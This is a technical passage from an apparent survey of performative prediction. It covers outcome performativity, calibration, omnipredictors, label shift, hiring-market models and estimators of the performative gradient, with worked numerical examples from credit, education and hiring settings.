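A second problem with applying the worst-case formula here is that the response rate measures how far people move, whereas total variation measures how much the distributions overlap. If every applicant had exactly three credit lines and shifted by 0.01, the old and new distributions wouldn't overlap at all, and their total variation distance would be 1. If the feature instead followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a response rate of 0.7 would give an L of only about 0.28 and a factor of about 2. The figure of 11 is right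 for a total-variation sensitivity of 0.7, but a response rate of 0.7 doesn't imply that sensitivity.

The result also describes growth rates, and the constants matter in practice. In a simulation with normally distributed outcomes, Mahrous and Di Pietro fitted the number of samples needed as 107/(1 − L)² + 97, which gives about 200 samples at L = 0 and 1,290 at L = 0.7. On the Kaggle credit data with a simulated response, the coverage of intervals calibrated on old data fell well below the intended 90% as the response grew. Retraining and then calibrating on fresh data kept coverage close to 90% but made the intervals wider.

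Averaging over applicants can even determine whether any guarantee is available. Suppose half of the applicants never respond and the other half have a sensitivity of 1.5. The worst case over applicants is then 1.5, and the impossibility result applies above 1. Averaging gives an overall L of 0.75, for which a guarantee is possible with about 16 times the data.

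## What happens when the model changes only the outcome?

Many US states use early warning systems that estimate each student's chance of graduating, so that schools can help the students who need it most. The estimate may affect whether a student graduates, but not the student's past test scores. Kim and Perdomo (*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, 2022) call this outcome performativity. In their setting, a person's features x come from a fixed distribution, the model gives that person a prediction ŷ, and the outcome y is 1 with probability p\*(x, ŷ) and 0 otherwise. So x is static and y is performative, while p\* is the same whichever model is in use.

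Besides static features, the definition requires that a person's outcome depend only on their features x and the prediction made for them. If a school can afford to help only 20 students, whether one student gets help depends on everyone else's scores, so this case doesn't meet the definition. The navigation system that Kehrenberg and colleagues use as an example doesn't meet it either, since a driver's travel time depends on what the system tells other drivers.

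The function p\* also depends on what people do with the prediction. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran an early warning system that gave each student a probability of graduating on time and a risk category of low, moderate or high. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no guidelines for acting on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what help students received. If schools changed how they used the scores, p\* would change too, even with the same model.

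### A separate problem for each x

The performative risk is an average over x, and the model can't change the weights in that average. If the predictor is unrestricted, one can therefore choose the best prediction for each x separately:

f\*(x) = the ŷ that minimises E[ℓ(x, ŷ, y)], where y is 1 with probability p\*(x, ŷ).

With a finite set of possible predictions, this only means trying each one. Kim and Perdomo point out that the resulting rule is at least as good as any other, for any distribution of x. This approach doesn't require convexity or a limit on how strongly the outcome responds to the prediction.

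This argument would fail if features were strategic, because a new prediction at one value of x could lead people to move there from other values. It also fails if the predictor is restricted. In a linear model θx, the prediction at x = 1 determines the prediction at x = 3, so the best θ is a compromise that depends on how common each value of x is.

Suppose that at some x, an event has probability 0.2 + 0.5p when the model forecasts it with probability p. The squared-error risk at this x is

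(0.2 + 0.5p)(1 − p)² + (0.8 − 0.5p)p² = 0.2 + 0.1p.

| Forecast p | Actual chance | Squared-error risk | Chance that the event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

The stable forecast is 0.4, the only one that matches the chance it produces. Retraining from 0.2 gives 0.3, then 0.35, and continues towards 0.4. The risk rises every round, from 0.22 towards 0.24.

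The optimal forecast is 0, although the event then happens 20% of the time. Its risk of 0.20 consists of 0.16 from the randomness of the event and 0.04 from the error in the forecast. At the stable forecast the error is zero, but the randomness contributes 0.24. A forecast of 0 has lower total risk because it makes the event rarer and so easier to predict.

In the biased coin example, the optimal model was overconfident by a few percentage points. Here the response is stronger, and the optimum is at the edge of the range. If the chance of the outcome rises by a for each unit of the forecast p, the coefficient of p² in the risk is 1 − 2a. When a is above 0.5, this coefficient is negative, so the risk is concave and the best forecast is 0 or 1. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues derive the same coefficient in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025).

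Whether a forecast of 0 is desirable depends on the event. If the event is a loan default, a forecast of 0 minimises both the error and the number of defaults. But suppose the event is graduation, and students do better when their teachers expect more of them (the Pygmalion effect). Squared loss does not account for which outcome is better, so a forecast of 0 still minimises it, even though this forecast produces the lowest graduation rate (20%, compared with 70% for a forecast of 1).

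Kim and Perdomo therefore distinguish losses for forecasting, such as squared error, from losses for steering, such as 1 − y, which depends only on the outcome. But minimising 1 − y would lead the system to predict that every student like this one is certain to graduate. Teachers would probably stop believing its predictions, and the response 0.2 + 0.5p would then no longer hold.

### Calibrated forecasts

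People who use a forecast to make decisions may want one they can take at face value, even if its risk is higher. A forecast is calibrated if events given a probability of 40% happen 40% of the time. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within each of a chosen collection of groups. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that when the features are static, there is always an efficient way to find such forecasts, however the outcome responds to them. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had shown only that a forecast matching the outcome exists, and their proofs required the response to be continuous.

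One suitable algorithm takes cases one at a time and receives each outcome before making the next forecast. In a new case, for each possible forecast p, it adds up the past errors, outcome minus forecast, giving more weight to cases with similar features and forecasts near p. It then picks a p at which this sum is zero. If the sum is positive even at p = 1, past forecasts near 1 were too low, so it forecasts 1. If the sum is negative even at p = 0, it forecasts 0. Two properties are shared with Farina and Perdomo's stable mixtures: the guarantee holds even if outcomes react to the forecasts, and each new person's forecast comes from a past forecasting rule drawn at random. With n cases, the remaining miscalibration shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

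For yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, Perdomo shows that a forecast multicalibrated with respect to a class of rules is also stable with respect to that class, but it can still be a poor forecast. His example has no features, and the chance of the event is p + 0.01 when the forecast p is at most 0.5 and p − 0.01 when it is higher. No single forecast equals the chance it produces, but an even mixture of 0.5 and a number just above it is correct on average and passes every calibration test that varies continuously with p. The mixture's risk is about 1/4, roughly the highest possible here, whereas a constant forecast of 0 or 1 has a risk of 0.01.

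### One model of outcomes for many losses

The best forecast in the table depends on the loss, but the response 0.2 + 0.5p doesn't. Anyone who knows p\* can therefore find the best rule for any loss without collecting new data. In practice p\* may be too complicated to learn, and Kim and Perdomo prove that a simpler approximation p̃ can be used instead.

For each loss, let f̃ be the rule that would be best if p̃ were correct. The model p̃ is a performative omnipredictor if, for every loss in a chosen collection, f̃ does nearly as well in reality as the best rule in a comparison class H. This holds if p̃ gives the average loss to within ε for every rule h in H and for each rule f̃:

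real loss of f̃ ≤ modelled loss of f̃ + ε ≤ modelled loss of h + ε ≤ real loss of h + 2ε.

The middle step holds because f̃ is the best rule under p̃. The approximation can be wrong about individuals as long as it gets these averages right.

The algorithm for learning p̃ starts with a probability of 1/2 everywhere and looks for a rule and a loss for which the modelled average is off by at least ε. It then corrects p̃ only at the predictions this rule makes. Every correction brings p̃ closer to p\* by at least a fixed amount, so with k possible predictions and losses between 0 and 1, the algorithm needs at most k/ε² corrections.

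Kim and Perdomo illustrate the advantage with x and ŷ both equal to 1 or −1 and

p\*(x, ŷ) = 1/2 + βxŷ.

If both values of x are equally common and predictions are random, neither x nor ŷ alone is correlated with the outcome. A logistic regression on x and ŷ without a product term therefore gives 1/2 for everyone, which doesn't help in choosing a prediction. The correction procedure doesn't need the product term to be specified in advance. It checks the rule ŷ = x, finds that the event happens more than half the time, and raises p̃ wherever ŷ and x agree. Checking ŷ = −x lowers p̃ wherever they differ.

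The distribution of x can change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a recession. Kim and Perdomo's method can handle a chosen set of such changes by including reweighted versions of the losses during training. This works because p\*(x, ŷ) stays the same when only the mix of people changes. The method doesn't cover changes in x that the predictions cause.

All of this requires data in which people received random predictions. To see how a rule h would perform, one looks at the people whose random prediction equaled h(x). A single such dataset is therefore enough to evaluate every rule without deploying any of them.

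### Why old data may not reveal the response

Most historical data come from a model that gave everyone with the same features the same prediction. Suppose the outcome is x + 0.5ŷ plus noise, and the old model predicted ŷ = x. Three formulas then fit the data equally well:

- x + 0.5ŷ, which is the true one,
- 1.5x, in which the prediction has no effect,
- 1.5ŷ, in which only the prediction has an effect.

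For someone with x = 2, all three give 3 under the old model. If a new model predicts 0 for this person, the three give 2, 3 and 0. More data from the old model would not help to choose between them. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, in general, the data alone can't separate the effect of x from the effect of the prediction if past predictions were a fixed function of x.

Leaving the predictions out of the analysis also causes errors when the deployed model changes. If the outcome responds linearly to the prediction with strength α, a model fitted to x alone has an extra squared error after the change, equal to α² times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. In the example, the formula 1.5x is off by 1, so its squared error is 1, which matches 0.5² × 2². Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend recording every prediction along with the features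 and the outcome. An analyst can then fit a second model that takes both x and ŷ as inputs, an approach they call "predicting from predictions". They identify three situations in which this second model can recover the true response.

If predictions are partly random, people with the same x can receive different predictions, and any systematic difference in their outcomes must come from the predictions. The data then cover every new model whose predictions had some chance of occurring under the old one. Some systems already add noise to their predictions to protect privacy. Deliberate randomisation is harder to justify. For a bank, it could mean setting interest rates at random, which regulation currently prevents. If the prediction affects people only through a yes-or-no decision, randomness in that decision is enough.

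Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, estimate how many random predictions it takes merely to detect an effect. They give half the people a prediction of 0 and half a prediction of 1, then test whether the outcomes differ. By their formula, detecting a change from 20% to 25% at the usual 5% significance level takes about 540 people per group, and a change from 20% to 21% takes about 12,500. With groups of these sizes, the expected result falls exactly at the significance threshold, so the test would detect a real effect only about half the time. An 80% chance of detection takes about twice as many people.

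The test also assumes that the effect is the same for everyone. In Kim and Perdomo's example with 1/2 + βxŷ, the event happens half the time in both groups, so the test would miss the effect however large β is.

The old model is **overparameterized**, as the term is used here, if it was more complex than the direct effect of x on the outcome. Suppose the direct effect is linear in x, but the old model's predictions ŷ also contained an x² term. Any x² pattern in the outcomes must then have come through the predictions, and the size of that pattern shows how strongly the predictions affect the outcome. This requires the effects of x and ŷ to be additive and, in the simplest version, the effect of ŷ to be linear.

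The data can't confirm that the direct effect of x is linear. Suppose the outcome is x + 0.3x² + 0.5ŷ and the old model predicted ŷ = x + x². An analyst who assumes a linear direct effect will get 0.7x + 0.8ŷ, which fits the old data perfectly but overstates the effect of the prediction by 60%.

Discrete predictions make the response to a prediction easier to measure. If a school's software labels students as high-risk when their score falls below a cutoff, students just above and just below it are nearly identical except for the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff measures the label's effect. This method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, requires everything else that affects graduation to vary smoothly around the cutoff. Cutoffs can, however, prevent retraining from converging.

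The jump gives the label's effect only for students near the cutoff. Applying it to everyone requires assuming that the label adds the same amount whatever the student's features, which is doubtful if extra tutoring helps some students more than others.

### Tests on census data

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on US census income data with simulated responses. They set each outcome to a linear function of the features, plus α times the model's prediction, plus noise. They used one model to generate the training outcomes and a very different one, trained on shuffled labels, to generate the test outcomes.

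With 200,000 training records and a linear, deterministic old model, a second model that included the old model's predictions had a larger error than one that ignored them. It attributed the whole outcome to the prediction, as the formula 1.5ŷ above does. Adding noise to the old predictions, giving the old model squared features, or rounding its predictions each reduced the error to about that of a model trained on data from the new deployment.

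In another test, a neural network with three hidden units determined the features' direct effect on the outcome. Including the old model's predictions helped once that model had more than three hidden units. With 200,000 records, even a small amount of noise in the old predictions was enough. With 5,000 records, the errors grew and became more variable as the new model's predictions moved away from the old ones. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore advise changing a deployed model gradually.

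The simulated response was always additive, so these results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not that real responses are additive. The method also assumes that one person's prediction doesn't affect another's outcome. If predictions do affect other people's outcomes, an experiment that changes a few people's predictions may give a poor estimate of what happens when a new model changes everyone's.

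### Learning when the response is known

Kirev and colleagues take the response as known and ask whether data collected before deployment are enough to find a good classifier. Their main map moves only the outcome given the features. If q is the original chance that y = 1 for someone with features x, the chance after deployment is

- a₁q + a₂ if the classifier predicts 1,
- a₃q + a₄ if it predicts the other class.

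In the placebo example, where a pessimistic prognosis raises a patient's probability of getting worse by a tenth of the difference between that probability and 1, a₁ = 0.9, a₂ = 0.1, a₃ = 1 and a₄ = 0. We can then score a classifier on the original data by changing the weight of its mistakes. A pessimistic prognosis for a patient who would have recovered counts as 0.9 of an error, because a tenth of these patients get worse as a result of the prognosis. An optimistic prognosis for a patient who would have got worse still counts as a full error.

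Kirev and colleagues prove that the average of these adjusted errors is an unbiased estimate of the performative risk. Any class of classifiers that is PAC learnable in the ordinary sense therefore stays learnable under this response. A class is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if, with enough data, one can get as close as one likes to the best classifier in the class with high probability.

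The classifier that minimizes this risk may not be best for patients. It gives a pessimistic prognosis when 0.9(1 − q) is less than q, or when q is above about 0.474. A patient with a 48% chance of getting worse receives a pessimistic prognosis, which raises the chance to 53%. The error rate for such patients is 47%, compared with 48% under an optimistic prognosis, because the pessimistic prognosis makes more of them get worse.

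If the four constants are known only to lie within intervals of total length ε, the learned classifier's error can exceed the best classifier's by up to 2ε, plus the usual sampling error. For any learning method, there is a case in which the excess error is at least ε/4 with probability at least one half, however large the sample.

The theorem also assumes that the training data were collected before the population responds to predictions. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where people in the sample have also responded to predictions, for example because they already use an app. In the worst case, the sample's responses make the predictions look right, while the wider population's responses make them wrong.

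Kirev and colleagues' method was more accurate than ordinary training in experiments on synthetic, credit and census data with simulated responses, and its advantage grew as the response became stronger. At the strongest response settings, its accuracy was as high as 100%, because it learned to predict a label that the simulated response then made certain.

They also tried retraining on the credit data. In one setting, retraining reached the same classifier as their method, but in another it alternated between two classifiers because of the constants in that setting. There, a person predicted to repay defaults with probability 0.48q + 0.52, which is always above one half, so the next classifier should predict default. The probability then becomes 0.8q, which is below one half for anyone with q under 0.625, so the classifier after that should predict repayment for them again.

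Kirev and colleagues extend their theorem to maps that may also move the features. They require that deployment multiply the probability of each data point by a bounded factor that depends only on the point and on the classifier's prediction for it. They added the restriction on what the factor can depend on later, to repair the proof. But if the class contains every possible cutoff on a single feature, this condition forces that feature to be static. Moving the cutoff changes the predictions, and so the factors, only for people between the old and new cutoffs. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so the total probability of that group can't change. Since this holds for every pair of cutoffs, the feature must have the same distribution under all of them.

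## How does a change in class proportions fit the split?

Under label shift, a model changes how many people belong to each class but not how features are distributed within each class. Label shift is easy to confuse with outcome performativity.

Suppose half of a firm's applicants are skilled, and its test passes 80% of skilled applicants and 20% of unskilled ones. After the firm adopts a new hiring rule, the skilled share rises to 70%. The last column of the table shows one way this increase could occur if only the outcome responded.

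| | Before | Label shift | Outcome performativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled applicants | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Applicants who pass | 50% | 62% | 50% |
| Skilled share of those who pass | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Skilled share of those who fail | 20% | 37% | 50% |
| Pass rate of skilled applicants | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Pass rate of unskilled applicants | 20% | 20% | 17% |

Under label shift, only the pass rates within each class stay the same. Even the chance of being skilled given the test result changes.

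A response cannot be both label shift and a change only in the outcome given the features, unless the features carry no information about the class. Under label shift, the share of class 1 goes from π to π′ while the distribution of features within each class stays the same. The overall distribution of features then changes by (π′ − π)(p(x | 1) − p(x | 0)), which is zero only if both classes have the same distribution of features. *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (Bracale, Maity and colleagues, 2024) describes the extra defaults that high interest rates cause as label shift. But if the rates leave the applicants' features unchanged, those defaults are a change in the outcome given the features.

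Whether y causes x or x causes y helps to decide which response to expect. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) calls label shift a reasonable assumption when y causes x. Diseases cause symptoms, for example, so a disease can become more common while its symptoms stay the same.

### Averaging within each class

Let π_k(θ) be the share of class k after the firm deploys θ, and let L_k(φ) be the average loss of model φ on members of class k. Because the features within a class are fixed, L_k doesn't depend on the deployed model. The decoupled risk is therefore

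DPR(θ, φ) = Σ π_k(θ) L_k(φ),

and setting φ = θ gives PR(θ) = Σ π_k(θ) L_k(θ).

The retraining proof needs a bound on how much the average gradient at φ changes when the firm deploys θ instead of θ′. With two classes, the change is exactly

(π₁(θ) − π₁(θ′)) · (∇L₁(φ) − ∇L₀(φ)).

Label shift changes the proportion of each class but leaves the distribution of data within each class fixed. This is the reverse of the case where age is static, in which the proportion of each age stays fixed and the distribution within each age changes.

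Suppose that π₁ changes by at most ρ per unit change in θ, and that the two class gradients never differ by more than G. The gradient gap is then at most ρG‖θ − θ′‖, and retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ρG < γ.

With more than two classes, ρ limits the total variation distance between the old and new proportions, and G is the largest difference between any two class gradients. As before, γ must hold for the average loss at every mix of classes that deployment can produce.

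This argument never compares the loss at two different feature values, so the loss need not be Lipschitz in the features. The features need not be numbers, and the loss can jump as they vary. Only the proportions π_k have to vary smoothly with the model.

The gain over the original theorem can be large. Let y be 1 or −1, let x be normal with mean y and variance 1, and let the loss be ½(y − θx)². The original theorem doesn't apply, because x is unbounded and so no finite β exists. But both classes have the same average loss, ½(1 − 2θ + 2θ²), so G is zero. Retraining reaches the optimal model θ = ½ in one round, however strongly the class proportions respond to the model.

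One can rewrite the fixed part of label shift, like other fixed conditional distributions, as an unobserved static variable. Here that variable is the pair of scores an applicant would get with and without skill. If the choice to become skilled is unrelated to this pair, the earlier condition E[β(z_s)ε(z_s)] < γ has a counterpart that uses the average length of the individual gradient differences. G, which uses class averages, is the length of the average difference. This is never greater than the average length, so G gives a bound that is at least as good. In the example above, G is zero but the average length is not.

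### An example where retraining finds the worst model

Suppose each person has a score that averages 1 in class 1 and −1 in class 0, with the same spread in both. The model is a single number θ between −1 and 1, and its loss is half the squared distance to the score. Leaving out the spread, which adds the same constant for every model, the class averages are

L₁ = ½(θ − 1)² and L₀ = ½(θ + 1)².

Let π₁ = ½ + cθ. For any share π₁, the best model is the average score, 2π₁ − 1, which equals 2cθ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies θ by 2c, so θ converges to 0 for any positive c below ½. The general bound gives the same factor, because ρ = c, the class gradients θ − 1 and θ + 1 differ by 2, and γ = 1.

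The performative risk is

(½ + cθ) · ½(θ − 1)² + (½ − cθ) · ½(θ + 1)² = ½ + (½ − 2c)θ²,

so its curvature is 1 − 4c.

| c | Retraining factor | Curvature of PR | Risk at the stable model, 0 | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.8 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.5, at 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5, at 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5, at every θ |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2, at −1 and 1 |

For c between ¼ and ½, retraining converges to the worst model. With c = 0.4 and a start at θ = 1, 90% of people belong to class 1 and the risk is 0.2. Retraining then gives θ = 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51, with risks of 0.31, 0.38 and 0.42. The risk rises because each step towards the average makes the smaller class larger, and a single number fits a more evenly split population less well.

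The shares are linear in θ here, so mixture dominance holds with equality, as it did for the biased coin, and the curvature is γ − 2ρG. If π₁ is curved and θ is a single number, the curvature of PR has another term, π₁″(L₁ − L₀), whose sign depends on which class has the higher loss.

### Hiring rules and the supply of skill

*Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (Somerstep, Sun and Ritov, 2024) studies reverse causal strategic classification, where people change their outcome and their features change as a result. Its main example is a labour-market model that Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury published in 1993.

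An employer hires everyone whose test score is above a cutoff θ and pays a wage w. Let H₁(θ) and H₀(θ) be the chances that a skilled and an unskilled worker clear the cutoff. Training costs each worker a different amount C, and a worker trains if

w(H₁(θ) − H₀(θ)) > C.

The skilled share π(θ) is the share of workers whose training cost is low enough for them to train. If the employer hires everyone or no one, training doesn't affect anyone's chance of a job, so nobody trains.

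As a numerical example, suppose scores run from 0 to 1, with H₁ = 1 − θ² and H₀ = (1 − θ)². Let costs be spread evenly from 0 to 1 and let the wage be 1, so that π(θ) = 2θ(1 − θ). The employer gains 2 from each skilled hire and loses 1 on each unskilled hire. An employer that takes the skilled share π as given chooses the cutoff (1 − π)/(1 + π).

| Policy | Cutoff | Skilled share | Share hired | Employer's gain per applicant | Workers' average wage minus training cost |
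|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire everyone | 0 | 0% | 100% | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stable | 0.37 | 46% | 62% | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Optimal | 0.45 | 50% | 54% | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Hire no one (also stable) | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The loss on a single applicant jumps when the cutoff passes their score, so it has no useful gradient. The class averages −2(1 − θ²) and (1 − θ)² are still smooth and convex, because averaging over the fixed spread of scores within each class removes the jumps.

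The convergence condition fails at a wage of 1, as it must when two policies are stable. For a general wage w, the constants are ρ = 2w, G = 4 and γ = 2, so the condition is w < ¼. Below that wage, retraining converges from every starting cutoff to hiring no one. For wages between ⅛ and ¼, the employer could do better than that. At w = 0.2, a cutoff of 0.79 would lead 7% of workers to train and give the employer a small gain.

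Somerstep and colleagues prove under more general conditions that optimal cutoffs produce a larger skilled share than stable ones. For intuition, they consider an employer that loses nothing on unskilled hires. If it takes the skilled share as given, it hires everyone, so nobody trains and it gains nothing. An employer that anticipates this response sets a cutoff that makes training worthwhile. When wages are high enough and skilled hires are valuable enough, the optimal cutoff raises the employer's gain by a guaranteed percentage.

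Somerstep and colleagues also simulated a market where skill varies continuously. The optimal policy again produced more qualified workers but left workers worse off in total, as in the table. A higher cutoff makes more people pay for training and gives fewer of them a job.

Coate and Loury built the model to explain how two groups with the same costs and test scores could end up with different skill levels. In the numerical case, the employer could use the cutoff 0.37 for one group and hire no one from the other, and the data from each group would confirm the policy applied to it. Retraining moves away from the second policy after any small change in the cutoff. Somerstep and colleagues prove that optimal policies nearly remove such gaps when a cutoff can separate skilled from unskilled workers almost perfectly and wages are high enough. In their simulations of a market where the groups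 affect each other, the optimal policy had no clear advantage in reducing the gaps.

All of this assumes that newly trained workers score like those who were already skilled, and that there is no gaming. Kirev and colleagues give the example of job candidates who memorise common interview questions, which improves their performance but not their underlying ability. Gaming of this kind changes the scores of unskilled candidates, so the bound must include a second term for movement within the classes. If that movement can change the average gradient by at most κ per unit of θ, the condition becomes ρG + κ < γ.

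Bracale and colleagues extend the model from classes to actions. Each person picks an action A from a finite list, and the distribution of features and outcome given A is fixed. The risk is therefore an average over actions. They point out that any distribution map fits this form if A is the whole data point, so the assumption restricts the response only when A contains less information than the data point.

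### When a class grows because the model recognises it

Class proportions can also change through imitation. Chen and colleagues use replicator dynamics from evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread. In their version, the new share of class 1 is its old share times the fraction of class 1 that the classifier classifies correctly, divided by the classifier's overall accuracy.

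Suppose both classes start at 50%, and the classifier is right about 90% of class 1 and 70% of class 0. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so the share of class 1 rises to 0.5 × 0.9/0.8, or about 56%. The error rates within the classes stay at 10% and 30%, so the overall error falls from 20% to 18.75%.

Chen and colleagues prove that the larger of a classifier's errors on the old and new data must be at least half the change in the class share, times one minus the gap between the classifier's true and false positive rates. In this example the bound is only 1.25%. Anyone who knows the new class share can get the exact error by reweighting the old error rates, as in the calculation above.

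Under this response rule, a useless classifier can also be performatively optimal. A classifier that puts everyone in class 1 is right about all of class 1, and its overall accuracy equals that class's old share p. The new share of class 1 is therefore p/p = 1, so the classifier makes no errors. It achieves this by eliminating the other class, which is an extreme case of steering.

### When proportions change differently across groups

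Class proportions can respond differently in different groups even when the overall proportions stay the same. For such cases, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, propose a conditional probability shift model, in which the probability of each class given some features z changes, while the distribution of the remaining features x given the class and z stays fixed.

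In their example, z is age and the class is whether a person has a disease. The disease rate falls from 20% to 10% among younger people and rises from 40% to 50% among older people. If the age groups are equally large, the overall rate stays at 30%, so a method that checks only the overall rate detects no change. The symptoms of ill people at a given age haven't changed, but the symptoms of ill people as a whole may have, because the share of ill people who are older has risen from 67% to 83%.

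Teisseyre and Mielniczuk show how to correct an old classifier. With two classes, the correction multiplies each patient's predicted odds by the new odds of disease in their age group and divides by the old odds. If the old prediction was 60%, the corrected prediction is 69% for an older patient and 40% for a younger one. The correction doesn't depend on how common each age group is.

Their model covers shifts from any cause. If a deployed model is the cause and z is static, the data have the form

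p(z_s) · p_θ(y | z_s) · p(x | y, z_s).

This case combines a static variable with a fixed conditional distribution. Within each group, the gradient changes by at most ρ(z_s)G(z_s) per unit change in θ, by the class-average argument. Averaging over the groups gives the condition E[ρ(z_s)G(z_s)] < γ.

A variation on the earlier example shows why the groups matter. Suppose half of the people are young, with average scores of 2 and −2 in the two classes and π₁ = ½ + 0.4θ. In the older half, both classes have an average score of 0 and π₁ = ½ − 0.4θ. The overall share of class 1 is then one half under every model. But retraining multiplies θ by 0.8 each round, and the performative risk has curvature −0.6, so retraining again converges to the worst model.

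*The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) studies a hiring and admissions model with this structure. Group sizes and the distribution of features among qualified and unqualified people in each group are fixed, but the share of qualified people in each group responds to the institution's decision rule. In one version, each of two equally large groups has its own linear rule that classifies its members perfectly, but the institution must use the same rule for everyone.

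Suppose the two rules are 45 degrees apart, the reward for acceptance is 0.8, and training costs range evenly from 0 to 1. If the institution uses the first group's rule, 80% of that group become qualified. In the other group, the rule accepts 75% of qualified and 25% of unqualified people, which halves the incentive, so only 40% become qualified.

If the institution gains more from accepting a qualified person than it loses from accepting an unqualified one, it prefers the rule that suits the group with more qualified members, and the gap persists. If the loss is larger, it prefers the rule that suits the other group. That group then trains more, the institution switches back, and each group's qualification rate alternates between 80% and 40% forever. Overall, 60% of people are qualified in every round.

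In this model, the proportions respond smoothly to the rule. The cycle arises because, between the two rules, the institution's average loss is linear in the angle. This makes γ zero, so even a small change in the proportions can move the best rule from one end to the other. Liu and colleagues show that a separate rule for each group would end the cycle, and 80% of each group would become qualified.

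## How does the split help in learning the response?

A bank can retrain using only data collected under its deployed model, but to find the optimal model, it also has to know how the data would change under models it hasn't deployed. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that finding the optimum usually requires exploring the whole distribution map, even when the map is smooth. The split leaves the bank less to explore, because only p_θ(z_p | z_s) depends on the model.

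### The gradient of the performative risk

Suppose D(θ) has a density p_θ(z). The performative risk is the integral of ℓ(z; θ)p_θ(z). Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives

∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p_θ(z)],

where z ~ D(θ) and all gradients are in θ. The logarithm appears because ∇p_θ = p_θ∇log p_θ, which turns the integral into an average over observable data. Borrowing Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's distinction, we can call the two averages the learning term and the steering term. The learning term treats the data as fixed, and the bank can estimate it from current data. The steering term also requires knowing how the density changes with θ.

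With the split, log p_θ(z) = log p(z_s) + log p_θ(z_p | z_s). The static part has no gradient in θ, so the steering term is

E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p_θ(z_p | z_s)].

The bank therefore does not have to model the distribution of the static variables, however complicated it is. The bank still needs to record these variables, because the loss and the response can both depend on them.

In the biased coin example, X is static, and a unit change in θ changes the chance of heads by εX. The steering term is −2εθ. At the stable model, θ = 0.25, the learning term is zero and the steering term is −0.1, so a larger θ would lower the risk even though retraining no longer changes θ. The two terms cancel at the optimal model, θ = 1/3.

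The learning term can have the wrong sign. Miller and colleagues give an example where z is normal with mean εθ and variance 1, and the loss is ½(z − θ)². The learning term is (1 − ε)θ, the steering term is ε(ε − 1)θ, and their sum is (ε − 1)²θ. With ε = 2, these are −θ, 2θ and θ. The optimal model is θ = 0, but retraining doubles θ every round.

### Estimating the steering term

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, introduced performative gradient descent, which estimates both terms and takes small steps downhill. It assumes that one knows the form of the density except for some quantity f(θ). For example, the data might be normal with a known spread and an unknown mean f(θ). Each round works as follows:

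1. Deploy θₜ and estimate f(θₜ) from the new data.
2. Average the loss gradient over the same data to get the learning term.
3. Compare the last H deployments with the current one, and regress the changes in f on the changes in θ. The slope estimates the derivative of f, which gives the steering term.
4. Move θ a small step against the sum of the two terms.

H should be at least the number of parameters, and the first H models come from ordinary gradient descent. The estimate in step 3 depends on the distance between deployments. If they are too close together, sampling noise hides the change in f, and if they are too far apart, the curvature of f distorts the slope.

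With the split, f only has to describe the performative variables. In Izzo and colleagues' spam simulation, only the spammers' features respond, so the method needs the derivative of only one class's mean. The method's final loss was about 9% lower than repeated gradient descent's, which uses the learning term alone. The split can also reduce the number of deployments needed. If people respond only to the weights on strategic features, as in the credit simulator, f depends on three parameters instead of eleven, and three comparisons could be enough.

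Conditioning on a static feature causes a difficulty when the feature is continuous. Each value of x then appears about once in the data, so one can't estimate a separate mean outcome for each x. Izzo and colleagues get around this by assuming y = b(θ)ᵀx + noise. They fit b by regression in each round and use differences between rounds to estimate its derivative. The steering term is then the average of

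(∂ℓ/∂y) · (db/dθ)ᵀx.

This formula doesn't need the distribution of x. In their simulation, the method's performative risk was less than a tenth of retraining's.

*Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* uses the same idea for any response of the form z = φ(u, θ), where u has a fixed distribution and φ is smooth and invertible. This is called a push-forward model, because φ pushes the fixed distribution forward onto the observed one. The steering term becomes

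E[(∂φ/∂θ)ᵀ ∇_z ℓ(z; θ)],

which multiplies the rate at which each data point moves by the slope of the loss in that direction. Static variables don't move, so only the slope in z_p counts. If z_p shifts by Πθ, the steering term is Πᵀ times the average of that slope. One needs to know Π but not the density of the data. The formula doesn't work for the coin, because a flip can't move smoothly from tails to heads. The version with log p_θ does.

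Where both versions apply, the push-forward estimate can be much less noisy than the other. The paper shows this for squared loss and independent, normally distributed coordinates that shift with θ. The table gives the variance of each estimate relative to that of the push-forward estimate when 3 of 100 coordinates respond and the model's average error is zero.

| Estimate of the steering term | Relative variance |
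|---|---|
| Log-density version | 2,652 |
| Log-density version, best constant subtracted from the loss | 51 |
| Log-density version, best function of z_s subtracted from the loss | 2.5 |
| Push-forward version | 1 |

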